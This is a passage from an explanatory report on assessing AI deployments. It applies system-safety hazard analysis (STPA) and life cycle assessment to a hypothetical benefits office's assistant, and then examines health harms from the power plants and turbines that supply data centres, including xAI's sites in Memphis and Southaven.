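STPA grew up in fields such as aviation, where people broadly agree on what counts as an accident. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on three AI systems:

- a Dutch system, still in development, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis
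- a Canadian project to let software choose insulin doses for people with diabetes
- tools that turn text into images, which artists use to plan videos

The lead researcher gathered information from the developers and from published work. For the image tools, the researcher also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The team drew three control diagrams for each case, covering different stages of development and use.

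The losses went well beyond injury. For the sepsis warning, they included a baby's death, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of patient privacy. For the image tools, they included loss of creativity and diversity. The team found three kinds of unsafe action. The first is a part malfunctioning, so an insulin pump might release too little insulin. The second is a poor design choice or misuse, such as a developer who might set a safety filter at the wrong level. The third is a breakdown in communication, which might give a team the wrong safety requirements.

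A recurring cause was missing feedback between teams. Model developers often used datasets that other people had assembled, and had no established way to report problems back to those people. At the hospital, a doctor who did not understand the reason for a warning might order the wrong test. Drawing the diagrams also led the team to ask whether doctors could ignore the warning. The software would constrain doctors if the hospital made its use compulsory.

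Rismani and colleagues concluded that the steps carried over to AI with a few adaptations, and they wrote a guide for people without safety training. But no standard list of losses suited all three systems, so analysts had to draw on the people affected and on research into algorithmic harm. It is also hard to draw a boundary around a model, because developers control its data and structure but not exactly what it learns. Describing every relationship as control and feedback also leaves out much of how colleagues persuade each other or decide together.

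The study shows that trained researchers can apply the method to quite different AI systems. It doesn't show that they find more of the important hazards than they would with another method, because the team made no such comparison. Only four graduate students tested an early draft of the guide. A benefits office could start with the guide, but should have someone experienced review the first analysis.

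### Small changes that add up

Control diagrams help analysts see how one supplier's decision affects another's. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" to mean the way effects build up as components and suppliers interact. They imagine an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's software classifies the combined text as a crisis, and the company's server attaches a crisis plan. The language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress.

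Something similar could happen to the benefits office's summaries. Suppose the seller has fixed the earlier problem by adding a line that warns about documents waiting to be scanned. Later the developer updates the model to give shorter answers, the seller instructs the model to put missing evidence first, and the office limits summaries to three lines. Each organisation can truthfully report that it made a small change and tested it. Any one of these changes might leave the warning in place, but together they push it off the screen.

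Neumann and Singh explain why common audits miss this. Model audits usually examine the model apart from the product, and component audits usually hold everything else constant. An audit of the finished product may detect the missing warning but cannot trace it to a combination of changes, because no supplier can see the whole chain. Publishing the model's internal details would not solve this, since the instructions and filters around the model could remain hidden.

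Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, because three changes that can each be present or absent produce eight versions of the product, and ten produce 1,024. The office could instead keep 100 difficult past claims and run them through the complete service after every change. It should also ask the seller to record the text at each stage, so that an investigator can find where a warning disappeared.

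Neumann and Singh offer a research agenda and a way of looking at AI systems, but they do not measure how often cascades cause harm. Some combinations cancel or reduce a fault. The concept is a good reason for the office to test the whole service, but the office cannot use it to estimate the risk.

### How far AI safety has accepted system safety

System safety still has a small place in AI safety policy, although there has been some progress. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described it as combining engineering and management to control hazards throughout a system's life, covering hardware, software, organisational structures and human factors. Dobbe, whose policy brief criticised the report's technical focus, welcomed this passage but pointed out that it did not appear in the executive summary.

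Dobbe objects more specifically to the report's definitions. Its glossary defined a system as models combined with components such as filters and user interfaces, which leaves out the users, and defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Under those definitions, the assistant's accurate summary of an incomplete file would raise no safety concern. Dobbe concludes that the report confused safety with the reliability of a model. This criticism is a little harsh because, as Dobbe acknowledges, the glossary also mentioned malicious use and damaging malfunctions in high-stakes settings.

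Dobbe also objects to the report's discussion of "unintended" harm from malfunctions, which centred on users' intentions. Once developers know that a model malfunctions in predictable ways, the harm is foreseeable, and they should not leave ordinary users to catch it. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office that knows caseworkers lack time to read files and still relies on them as the final check.

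The brief's strongest claim is that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron. Following Leveson, Dobbe describes a "curse of flexibility": software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody fully understands the result. This is a good argument against treating a general model as safe in itself, but a weaker one against every use of such a model, because Dobbe also accepts that unreliable parts can work safely inside a well-designed system. The office could limit the assistant to summaries and use an ordinary database search to list missing documents. Dobbe similarly recommends simpler tools for many safety-critical tasks.

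*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for system safety assessment, which covers human error, insider threats and interactions with social and economic structures. Part of this assessment concerns whether a system keeps working "as intended" when something goes wrong. Leveson's theory is broader because it also covers harm that occurs when everything works as intended. The document also acknowledges that audits of whole systems and organisations are not common in AI.

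### Where the method fails

A control diagram needs a stated purpose. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general-purpose model without stating where and how people will use it is intractable, because there are too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes defining the operating conditions and assessing each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design. The benefits office can do this for summaries and letters, but its analysis will not cover a caseworker who asks the assistant for medical advice about a claimant. The office should block such uses or analyse them too. Software agents make it harder to keep the system within the analysed uses, because they may choose tools and outside services during a task. The analysts can then only specify which services the agent may use and which actions need a person's approval.

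Analysts also have blind spots. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to AI coding agents inside a hypothetical AI company. They warn that other analysts could reasonably draw a different structure from the same sources and find different hazards. They also left detail out of their diagrams to keep them manageable. A written analysis at least lets others inspect these choices. The office could have two groups draw the structure separately, with a caseworker and a claimants' representative in each, and investigate every difference.

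Evidence on STPA's performance is mixed. Leveson and Thomas, who have an obvious interest in its success, report that in every comparison they knew of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, while using far fewer resources. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods, using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements, but it also took the most time. A small group of students may not represent experienced engineers, but the result is a reason to doubt that STPA always uses fewer resources.

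Language models could reduce the work of finding hazards, but they can miss hazards too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that software that helps with a safety analysis is itself safety-relevant, and applies STPA to such a tool. If the benefits office used the assistant's own model to look for hazards in the assistant, it would also need people to search independently.

A diagram also goes out of date. Carlucci and colleagues found that ordinary variations in daily work could gradually weaken safeguards without any single failure. The office's procedure may require caseworkers to open every file, while in practice they do so only on quiet days. The analysts should watch caseworkers at work before finishing the diagram, and revise it when targets, software or staffing change. Evidence from live use can help them find other changes.

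STPA looks for the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so a rare problem and a daily one may look the same on the list. Carlucci and colleagues could not add probabilities to their study, partly because catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, so there is no record to count from. The benefits office can estimate probabilities from its past cases. If it checked 400 randomly chosen closures and found that in eight of them a decisive document was in the scanning queue, it would estimate a rate of 2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 4%. For 100,000 closures a year, that means roughly 1,000 to 4,000 wrong decisions. The office can use such figures to decide what to fix first and to support its later safety argument.

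A correct analysis helps little if managers ignore it. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations often knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and did not act on them. Under commercial pressure, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military aircraft. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX-8, and Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences before a series of fatal accidents. A seller might similarly cite another office's good results. The benefits office should check whether that office has the same scanning delay and daily targets, and name a manager who can suspend the summaries if they differ.

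## Measuring energy, carbon, water and materials

Hazard analysis helps the benefits office find ways its own arrangements could harm claimants. Most of the assistant's environmental effects occur elsewhere, in data centres, power plants, chip factories and mines. The office can estimate them with life cycle assessment, a standard method that adds up environmental effects from raw materials to disposal.

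### Setting up a life cycle assessment

An assessor states the goal, lists everything the service uses and emits, calculates the environmental impacts from that list, and interprets the results. A carbon footprint is a simpler version that covers only climate change. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) note in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* that assessors of services such as generative AI commonly start with the footprint and extend it later.

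The goal determines the functional unit, which is the amount of service that every figure refers to. A figure per query helps the office compare two chat products, and a figure per year of service helps it decide whether to buy one. For software that works through many steps, a figure per successful task is better. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), one model finished every task but got only 76% of them right, so its energy per finished task was about a quarter lower than its energy per successful one. Likewise, if a caseworker has to ask three times for a usable letter, the figure for that letter should include all three queries.

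The inventory lists what the service uses and emits, including kilowatt-hours, litres of water and servers. The assessor then groups these by type of impact. Climate impact is measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, usually over 100 years. Water consumption is water that evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source. Resource depletion is measured in kilograms of antimony, a scarce metal, and scarcer materials get more weight, so extracting a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony. This measure covers the loss of deposits but not miners' working conditions.

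When interpreting the result, the assessor changes the uncertain assumptions one at a time to see which of them could reverse the conclusion.

### The basic formula

For carbon, most assessments use some version of this sum:

Emissions per query = (electricity used by the chips and servers × facility overhead × carbon intensity of the grid) + a share of hardware manufacture + a share of training

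Facility overhead, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A value of 1.2 means cooling and power conversion add 20% to the electricity the computers use. Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour generated.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power drawn by the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh): 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines and 0.02 for overhead. At Google's figure of 94 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, generating this electricity emitted 0.023 grams. Hardware manufacture and some direct emissions added 0.010 grams. The total of 0.033 grams, which Google rounds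 to 0.03, excludes training.

### Choices that change the result

To include training in the footprint of each request, an assessor divides the training emissions by the number of requests the model will ever answer. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) gives a published estimate of 552 tonnes for training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. That is 0.55 grams per request if the model answers a billion requests, and less than 0.006 grams if it answers 100 billion. Nobody knows the total number of requests while the model is still in use, and developers rarely report the failed runs and experiments that came before the final training.

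Idle capacity matters because companies keep spare machines running for busy periods and breakdowns. Elsworth and colleagues also tried a narrower method, counting only active chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, and got 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiled 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use, and only one fully counted idle machines.

The assessor also has to choose between average and marginal emissions figures for electricity. Suppose half of a grid's power comes from nuclear plants, which emit almost nothing while running, and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average is about 200 grams. But if only the gas plants increase output when a data centre opens, each extra kilowatt-hour emits 400 grams. The average suits dividing existing emissions among customers. The benefits office wants to know how much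 its purchase adds, and the marginal figure is closer to that, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on which plants respond and what companies build later.

Counting clean-power purchases can change the carbon figure more than any of Google's engineering boundaries. In 2024 the grids supplying Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is the "location-based" figure. The figure of 94 grams is "market-based" because it credits the company for clean electricity bought under contract. Using the location-based figure, the median prompt would emit about 0.093 grams, nearly three times as much. Such contracts may help to finance new clean plants, which is a good reason to report them. But they don't change which plants supply a data centre on a windless night, or who breathes the pollution from those plants. The rules are still developing. *Actions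 and Market Instruments* (2026), a draft from GHG Protocol, the main standard-setter for corporate carbon accounting, proposes to cover how companies report these contracts. The office should ask its supplier for both figures.

Water figures depend on whether the assessor counts only the data centre or also the power plants that supply it, many of which use water for cooling. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers only the data centres.

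### Dividing shared equipment: the Lucie 7B assessment

Many customers share a data centre, so an assessor needs an allocation rule to divide its footprint among them. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) give an unusually detailed example in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. Lucie is a French language model, trained for about three months on a group of Nvidia H100 chips in Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.

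This part of the machine has an annual footprint of 417.5 tonnes of CO2e. Electricity accounts for 54% of this, and the other 46% comes from manufacturing and small amounts of leaked refrigerant and diesel. Léobet and colleagues divided the total by the hours the chips worked in a year, which gave 36.7 grams per chip-hour. Lucie used 574,564 chip-hours, so its share was 21.1 tonnes.

Manufacture makes up so much of the total because French electricity is very clean, at 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour. At Google's location-based figure of 345 grams, the same training would have emitted about 190 tonnes, only about 5% of it from manufacture. The result also depends on how long the equipment is assumed to last. Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from making chips and servers over ten years, including four years of lighter use at the end. Over five years, Lucie's share would rise to about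 25 tonnes.

The water figure shows how an allocation rule can go wrong. Lucie used about 5% of the chip-hours in its part of the machine, and Léobet and colleagues assigned it 5% of the whole site's water consumption, or 76 cubic metres. But that part of the machine draws only about 47% of the site's electricity. Allocating the water by electricity use instead would give Lucie about 36 cubic metres. Including the water used by power plants would add roughly 450 cubic metres, at the 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour that the assessment quotes for French electricity.

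The assessment leaves out failed runs, the building and all later use of the model. It relies on Nvidia's own figure for making the chips, which covers only part of the process. The site supplies waste heat to a local heating network, and Léobet and colleagues report this heat separately instead of subtracting it. These choices are debatable, but the report states them, so a reader can redo the calculation.

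### The benefits office's 20 million queries

According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), generating a 400-token answer with its model Mistral Large 2 emits 1.14 grams of CO2e, consumes 45 millilitres of water and depletes resources equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Multiplying the two companies' figures by 20 million gives the following totals.

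| Effect per year | Google's median prompt | Mistral's 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.8 megawatt-hours | Not published |
| Carbon | 0.6 tonnes CO2e | 22.8 tonnes CO2e |
| Water | 5.2 cubic metres | 900 cubic metres |
| Resource depletion | Not published | 3.2 kg antimony equivalent |

Even the higher carbon figure is only about 11 kilograms a year per caseworker. The depletion figure is equivalent to extracting about 1.4 kilograms of gold.

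The first column is probably too low for a real office. Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the average, but a yearly total depends on the average. If 1% of the office's queries were far heavier than the rest, multiplying the median by 20 million would miss most of the electricity used. The figures are also old. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and products have changed a lot since. Google's result is close to other estimates, though. Bahi found five separate estimates for ordinary chat answers, including Google's, that ranged only from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

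Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's unrounded one. Mistral uses location-based accounting for electricity. Applying the same method to Google raises its figure to 0.093 grams and reduces the gap to about 12-fold, so the difference in electricity accounting explains a factor of nearly three.

The remaining factor of 12 is harder to attribute to specific causes. Mistral's boundary includes all significant upstream effects, which may cover more manufacturing than Google's. The companies' models, grids and chips also differ. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*. Mistral AI reports that impacts are roughly proportional to model size, but Google discloses neither the size of the model behind its median prompt nor the length of the answer. Outsiders cannot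 separate these causes because Mistral published no energy figure.

The water gap is even larger, at about 173-fold. Adding power-plant water at the French rate would raise Google's figure only from 0.26 to 0.47 millilitres, leaving a gap of nearly 100-fold. Water used in manufacturing and differences between models and power plants presumably account for the rest. Google measured its own machines. Mistral had two consultancies review its study but calls the result a first approximation. The office should therefore treat 5 and 900 cubic metres as two published cases and not assume that its supplier falls between them.

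### When the assistant becomes an agent

The totals change greatly when the assistant works as an agent, planning a task and calling the model many times to finish it. In August 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reproduces the analysis. His 1,138 prompts triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model, and he estimated energy use at about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

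If all 20 million of the office's queries used that much, the yearly total would be 3,000 megawatt-hours, with a range of 1,200 to 5,800. At the US average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, this would emit about 1,020 tonnes of CO2e, with a range of roughly 410 to 1,980. That is an extreme case, since looking up a benefit rule takes far less work than writing software. More realistically, the office might give 1% of its queries to an agent. Those 200,000 tasks would use 30 megawatt-hours, more than six times the total for the other 19.8 million queries if each used Google's median.

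The figure of 150 Wh is much less certain than the chat figures. It comes from one heavy user's logs, and Anthropic publishes no energy data to check it against. The main uncertainty is how much energy rereading uses. At each step an agent rereads its earlier work, most of which the system has stored in a partly processed form called a cache. About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were rereadings of this kind. He assumed that each used 10% as much energy as a new token, and tried 1% and 25% as limits.

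That assumption also makes a large difference in a second set of logs, which covers one engineer's 752 tasks over ten weeks (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026, *Re-Reading Is Not Free*). EcoLogits, a common estimation tool, leaves out the text that a model reads and gives a total of about 10 kWh, or 13 Wh per task. The paper's own method, which counts rereading, gives about 250 kWh, or 330 Wh per task. Nobody has checked either method against metered electricity for such long tasks. Reread text makes up 95% of the tokens, so leaving it out altogether is hard to defend, but the actual energy use could still be well below the higher estimate.

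Model size also affects energy use. In *AgentStop* (2026), a programming agent running on a small local model used only about 3 Wh per failed task, although a task could take 50 or 60 calls. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured energy use on several programming tasks and found that it generally rose as developers added agents to a workflow.

The office could run a pilot on a few hundred claims and record every call. Embedding Project's *Estimating GHG emissions from AI use* describes a framework by the company Watershed that reports emissions per million tokens, a unit that businesses already track for billing. For agents, the office should count different kinds of token separately, because a single rate for all of them could be badly wrong. Bahi's database lists estimates from Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) of 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh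 per million read for the first time and 39 Wh per million reread. The pilot might also show savings. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task without the text left over from earlier ones would have cut their engineer's total by about 60%.

### Training and use in AI video

Assessments of a whole type of service can include the training and idle time that per-query figures often leave out. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (November 2026) estimated the worldwide footprint of text-to-video services. They recorded new public videos on OpenAI's Sora for 54 days, tracked a counter on another company's website, and added numbers published by six other providers. From these they estimated a 2026 total of about 7.2 billion videos, 724 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 124,300 tonnes of CO2e.

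Generating one video took 24 Wh of chip energy on average. Including idle time, overhead, training and storage raised the total to about 100 Wh, so an office that relied only on a chip test would miss about three-quarters of the energy used.

Use caused about 69% of the emissions and training about 31%. The evidence for the training share is weak. No provider in the study discloses its training energy, so Coignion and colleagues scaled up figures from small open models and assumed 20 to 40 training runs a year across the industry. The split may also differ for text, since Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that use may account for more than 90% of the computing for language models. If Mistral's per-answer figure covers use alone, adding training would raise the office's 22.8 tonnes to about 25 if use accounts for 90% of the total, or about 33 if it accounts for 69%, as in the video study.

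The researchers ran their model 10,000 times with different assumptions. After excluding the highest and lowest 5% of results, the top of the range was 2.4 times the bottom for electricity and 17 times for emissions. Most of the extra uncertainty about emissions came from not knowing which grids supplied the power. The researchers call their estimates a lower bound, which is reasonable because they leave out video editing, sound and streaming. But the assumed number of training runs could be too high, which makes the lower bound less certain.

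### Tiny figures and large totals

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (415 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. This total may seem to conflict with the finding that a prompt uses less energy than nine seconds of television.

Short chats can use little energy even though data centres use a lot in total. Bahi calculates that a billion chat messages a day, at 0.34 Wh each, would draw about 14 megawatts on average. A forecast for all data centres in 2026 implies an average of 64,500 megawatts, so short chats would account for about 0.02% of the total. The rest goes to training, video, agents, spare capacity and a lot of computing unrelated to generative AI. In the same forecast, servers built for AI account for only 31% of the total.

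Bahi estimates that if a billion people each sent 20 short messages and delegated ten agent tasks a day, they would need about 63,000 megawatts, nearly as much as all data centres together. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it depends on Hausfather's uncertain figure of 150 Wh per agent task. But it shows why a small figure for a median prompt is poor evidence about the industry's future demand. The median figure is also poor evidence about the effects on any one town, because data centres draw power and water from specific places.

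### Rebound effects

Efficiency gains may not reduce total use, because people often use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this a rebound effect. If a new model halves the energy per query but people send 50% more queries, total energy falls by 25% instead of 50%. If they send three times as many queries, it rises by 50%. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, an economist who described it for coal in 1865.

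Recent history fits this pattern. Hausfather reports that AI chips do about 150 times as much calculation per unit of energy as in 2016, yet AI's total energy use has kept growing. Coignion and colleagues cite figures showing that Google's monthly processing rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 to more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that Google's overall emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite better efficiency and more renewable power.

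These figures show that demand grew faster than efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became much more capable, and companies added them to products that people already used. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains. Koomey (2026) says in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released* that current economic models do not represent technological change in enough detail to test such interactions, and that new models may be necessary.

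Past forecasts of runaway demand are another reason for caution. McKibben recalls in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* that in 1999 the US coal industry expected information technology to need half the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres, which are only part of that technology, used 1.9% of US electricity in 2018. But their share had reached 4.4% by 2023, so demand won't necessarily stay low just because the old forecast was wrong.

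In the video study's main scenario, the number of videos grows about 13-fold by 2030 and emissions grow 74-fold, mostly because videos become longer and sharper. If use and quality stayed at their 2026 levels, emissions would fall by about two-fifths, which shows that efficiency can reduce the total when demand is stable. Coignion and colleagues chose the growth in demand themselves and left rebound effects out of the model, so the projected rise in emissions is not evidence of a rebound.

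The benefits office can check its own records for a rebound. Suppose a new version of the assistant uses half as much electricity per query, and managers respond by raising targets until caseworkers send 100 queries a day instead of 40. The seller could truthfully advertise a 50% improvement while the office's yearly electricity use rose by 25%. The contract should therefore require the seller to report the yearly total as well as the average per query.

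## Assessing harm to people who live near data centres and power plants

A footprint gives the amount of carbon, water or electricity behind a service, but it doesn't show who is harmed. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but a tonne of nitrogen oxides does more harm upwind of a city than upwind of a desert. To assess harm to neighbours, the benefits office needs to know where its supplier's data centres and power plants are, who lives around them and what pollution reaches those people.

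### From emissions to illness

Burning gas, diesel or coal releases nitrogen oxides (NOx), often sulphur dioxide, and fine particles known as PM2.5, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Some of the gases turn into more fine particles as they travel. Assessors estimate the resulting harm in six steps:

1. Emissions: measure the exhaust, or multiply the electricity generated by an emission rate.
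2. Spread: use a model of wind and chemistry to estimate how much the pollution raises concentrations in each place.
3. Exposure: find out how many people live in each place, and how old they are.
4. Dose-response: take from studies of large populations the extra risk that each increase in concentration brings.
5. Cases: apply the extra risk to the number of deaths and illnesses that already occur.
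6. Money: put a value on each case and add up the values.

For deaths, steps 4 and 5 often use this formula, in which β is the strength of the dose-response relation:

Extra deaths = existing deaths × (e^(β × rise in concentration) − 1)

Suppose a power plant raises PM2.5 by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre in a city where 1,000 adults die each year. COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), uses a β of 0.00639 for its low estimate and 0.01133 for its high one, which gives between 0.6 and 1.1 extra deaths a year. The choice of β alone nearly doubles the estimate, and errors in the emissions or the wind model add further uncertainty. Nobody can identify which deaths the plant caused, because it slightly raises the risk for everyone.

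The EPA assumes that PM2.5 has no safe level, so a plant can meet every air-quality standard and still add deaths to the estimate.

### A national estimate for US data centres

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied these steps to all US data centres, including those that do no AI work. The current version, revised in 2026, divides the country into 14 grid regions. If data centres used 5% of a region's electricity, the paper attributes 5% of the pollution from that region's power plants to them.

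Han and colleagues also included diesel backup generators. Virginia publishes permits for these, and they assumed that generators emit 10% of what the permits allow. The actual share in Virginia was about 7% in 2023, mostly from testing and maintenance. They then applied Virginia's emissions per megawatt-hour to other states.

| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (terawatt-hours) | 176 | 325 | 580 |
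| Premature deaths | 433 (320–546) | 705 (529–880) | 1,262 (947–1,576) |
| Health cost (billions of dollars) | 6.7 (5.0–8.3) | 11.7 (8.9–14.4) | 20.9 (16.0–25.9) |

*The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers*, a report by the advocacy group Environmental Protection Network, quotes a 2028 health cost of $11.7–20.9 billion, with about 1,300 deaths in the high-growth case. Both figures match the current version. But the range reflects only two forecasts of demand. Including uncertainty about dose-response widens it to $8.9–25.9 billion. In 2023, data centres accounted for about 1.3% of the health cost of all US stationary fuel burning.

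Power plants cause about 92% of the estimated cost, so many of the people harmed live far from any data centre. Several counties in West Virginia are among the worst affected, partly because coal plants there supply data centres in Virginia. In the worst-affected county, the cost per household is about seven times the national average. Pollution from backup generators also crosses state lines. Virginia's generators cost households in Montgomery County, Maryland, an estimated $47 a year, compared with $30 in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres.

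The estimate depends heavily on a few assumptions. If a long power cut made Virginia's generators emit everything their permits allow, their yearly health cost would rise from $220–300 million to $2.2–3.0 billion. The forecasts of power-plant emissions reflect regulations as of May 2018. Allocating pollution by average electricity use could understate the effect of new demand that keeps an old coal plant open. The totals leave out chip factories, and the estimate does not model large gas plants built on site for a single data centre. Han and colleagues warn against using their results to support or oppose a particular project. Judging a project requires evidence from the site itself.

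### Measuring pollution from xAI's turbines

The best-studied site is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It opened in September 2024 and used gas turbines for power. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and a critic of the company, wrote to Musk that the site had eventually used 35 turbines. The county health department had said they needed no permit, but according to Pallone it never made clear which exemption applied. Lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that they would sue. xAI then removed all but 15 turbines and obtained a permit for those, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural Gas Power Grab for Musk AI Data Center in Memphis*.

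Early measurements around Colossus 1 were mixed. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues ran xAI's reported emissions through a standard air model and estimated that fine particles would rise by about 1% in two neighbourhoods where levels were already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles, and two days of monitoring on the ground broadly agreed with the model. An analysis for TIME magazine found that average levels of nitrogen dioxide (NO2), one of the nitrogen oxides, had risen by 3% and peak levels close to the site by 79%.

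These findings can all be correct, since they concern different pollutants and a peak can rise sharply while the average barely changes. But two days of monitoring provide little evidence about pollution over a year, and a peak depends on a few readings that unusual weather could affect. The area's long history of industrial pollution also makes it hard to attribute any resident's asthma to the turbines.

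Cameras can also provide evidence. A retired Texas regulator who reviewed gas-imaging video of the Memphis site told Gas Outlook (2026) that it showed a significant plume. Such video can show that gas is escaping and which way it drifts, but not how much of it residents breathe. Thermal drone footage can show which turbines are hot and therefore running, which is useful in a dispute over permits.

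The evidence is much stronger for a larger group of turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which powers the Colossus 2 data centre just across the state line in Memphis. The site had 18 turbines in August 2025 and 69 by July 2026, when the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* listed them. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most of the NOx from exhaust.

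Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite readings of NO2 from April to July 2026 with readings at the same hours and dates in the two previous years. After they subtracted the change in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away, the increase within 5 kilometres of the turbines was about 49% of the earlier level. This was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the United States.

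There is strong evidence that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as more turbines arrived, and it extended downwind. Two other power plants are nearby, but they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase. However, a satellite measures all the NO2 in the lower atmosphere above a place, so the NO2 in the air people breathe at street level may not have risen by 49%.

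About 116,100 people live in the area of greatest increase. About 76% are Black, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The nearest official NO2 monitor that was recently active is 25 kilometres away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, with a health cost of $49 million. About 82% of these deaths occur outside Mississippi, and half occur more than about 150 kilometres from the site, because the fine particles take hours to form. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma and other direct effects of NO2, which would mainly affect people in the neighbourhoods around the turbines. Using a more recent dose-response study raises the estimate to about 8.5 deaths a year.

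The largest disagreement is about emissions. Qiang and colleagues calculated an average of 216 kilograms of NOx an hour from the list of turbines, their emission rates and their running time. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used satellite images of the plume to estimate 870 kilograms an hour, give or take 165. Under Qiang and colleagues' health model, the higher figure would mean about 18 deaths a year instead of 4.4.

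The two estimates cover slightly different periods, and the higher average includes a very high reading in August. Gauld and colleagues also multiplied their raw result by 1.78, because their method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. Even without that adjustment, their result of 489 kilograms is more than twice the lower estimate. Qiang and colleagues checked their lower estimate against gas deliveries, which implied 181 to 309 kilograms an hour in late summer. Continuous monitors in the exhausts could resolve the disagreement, but Mississippi did not require them on the temporary turbines.

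### How regulators, the company and the courts responded

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) exempted the Southaven turbines from permits because it classed them as "mobile", since they sat on trailers, and "temporary", since each would stay for less than 12 months. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* reports that the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines for the site in March 2026. In July, xAI agreed to a schedule for retiring the temporary turbines, some of them up to five months after their original deadline, according to Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). The schedule was amended in September, and most turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) now have deadlines between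 March and July 2027.

Gauld and colleagues calculate that the site emitted about 19 times as much NOx as expected under its March permit. That permit covers only the permanent turbines, which must all have SCR. The comparison therefore shows how much cleaner the permanent plant should be, but it doesn't show that the temporary turbines violated the permit.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. xAI argued that it had relied on the regulator's exemption and that the NAACP lacked standing to sue. The US Department of Justice, Mississippi's governor and a defence official also asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The defence official warned that a loss of power would hamper military operations that use xAI's model, according to IBTimes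 UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

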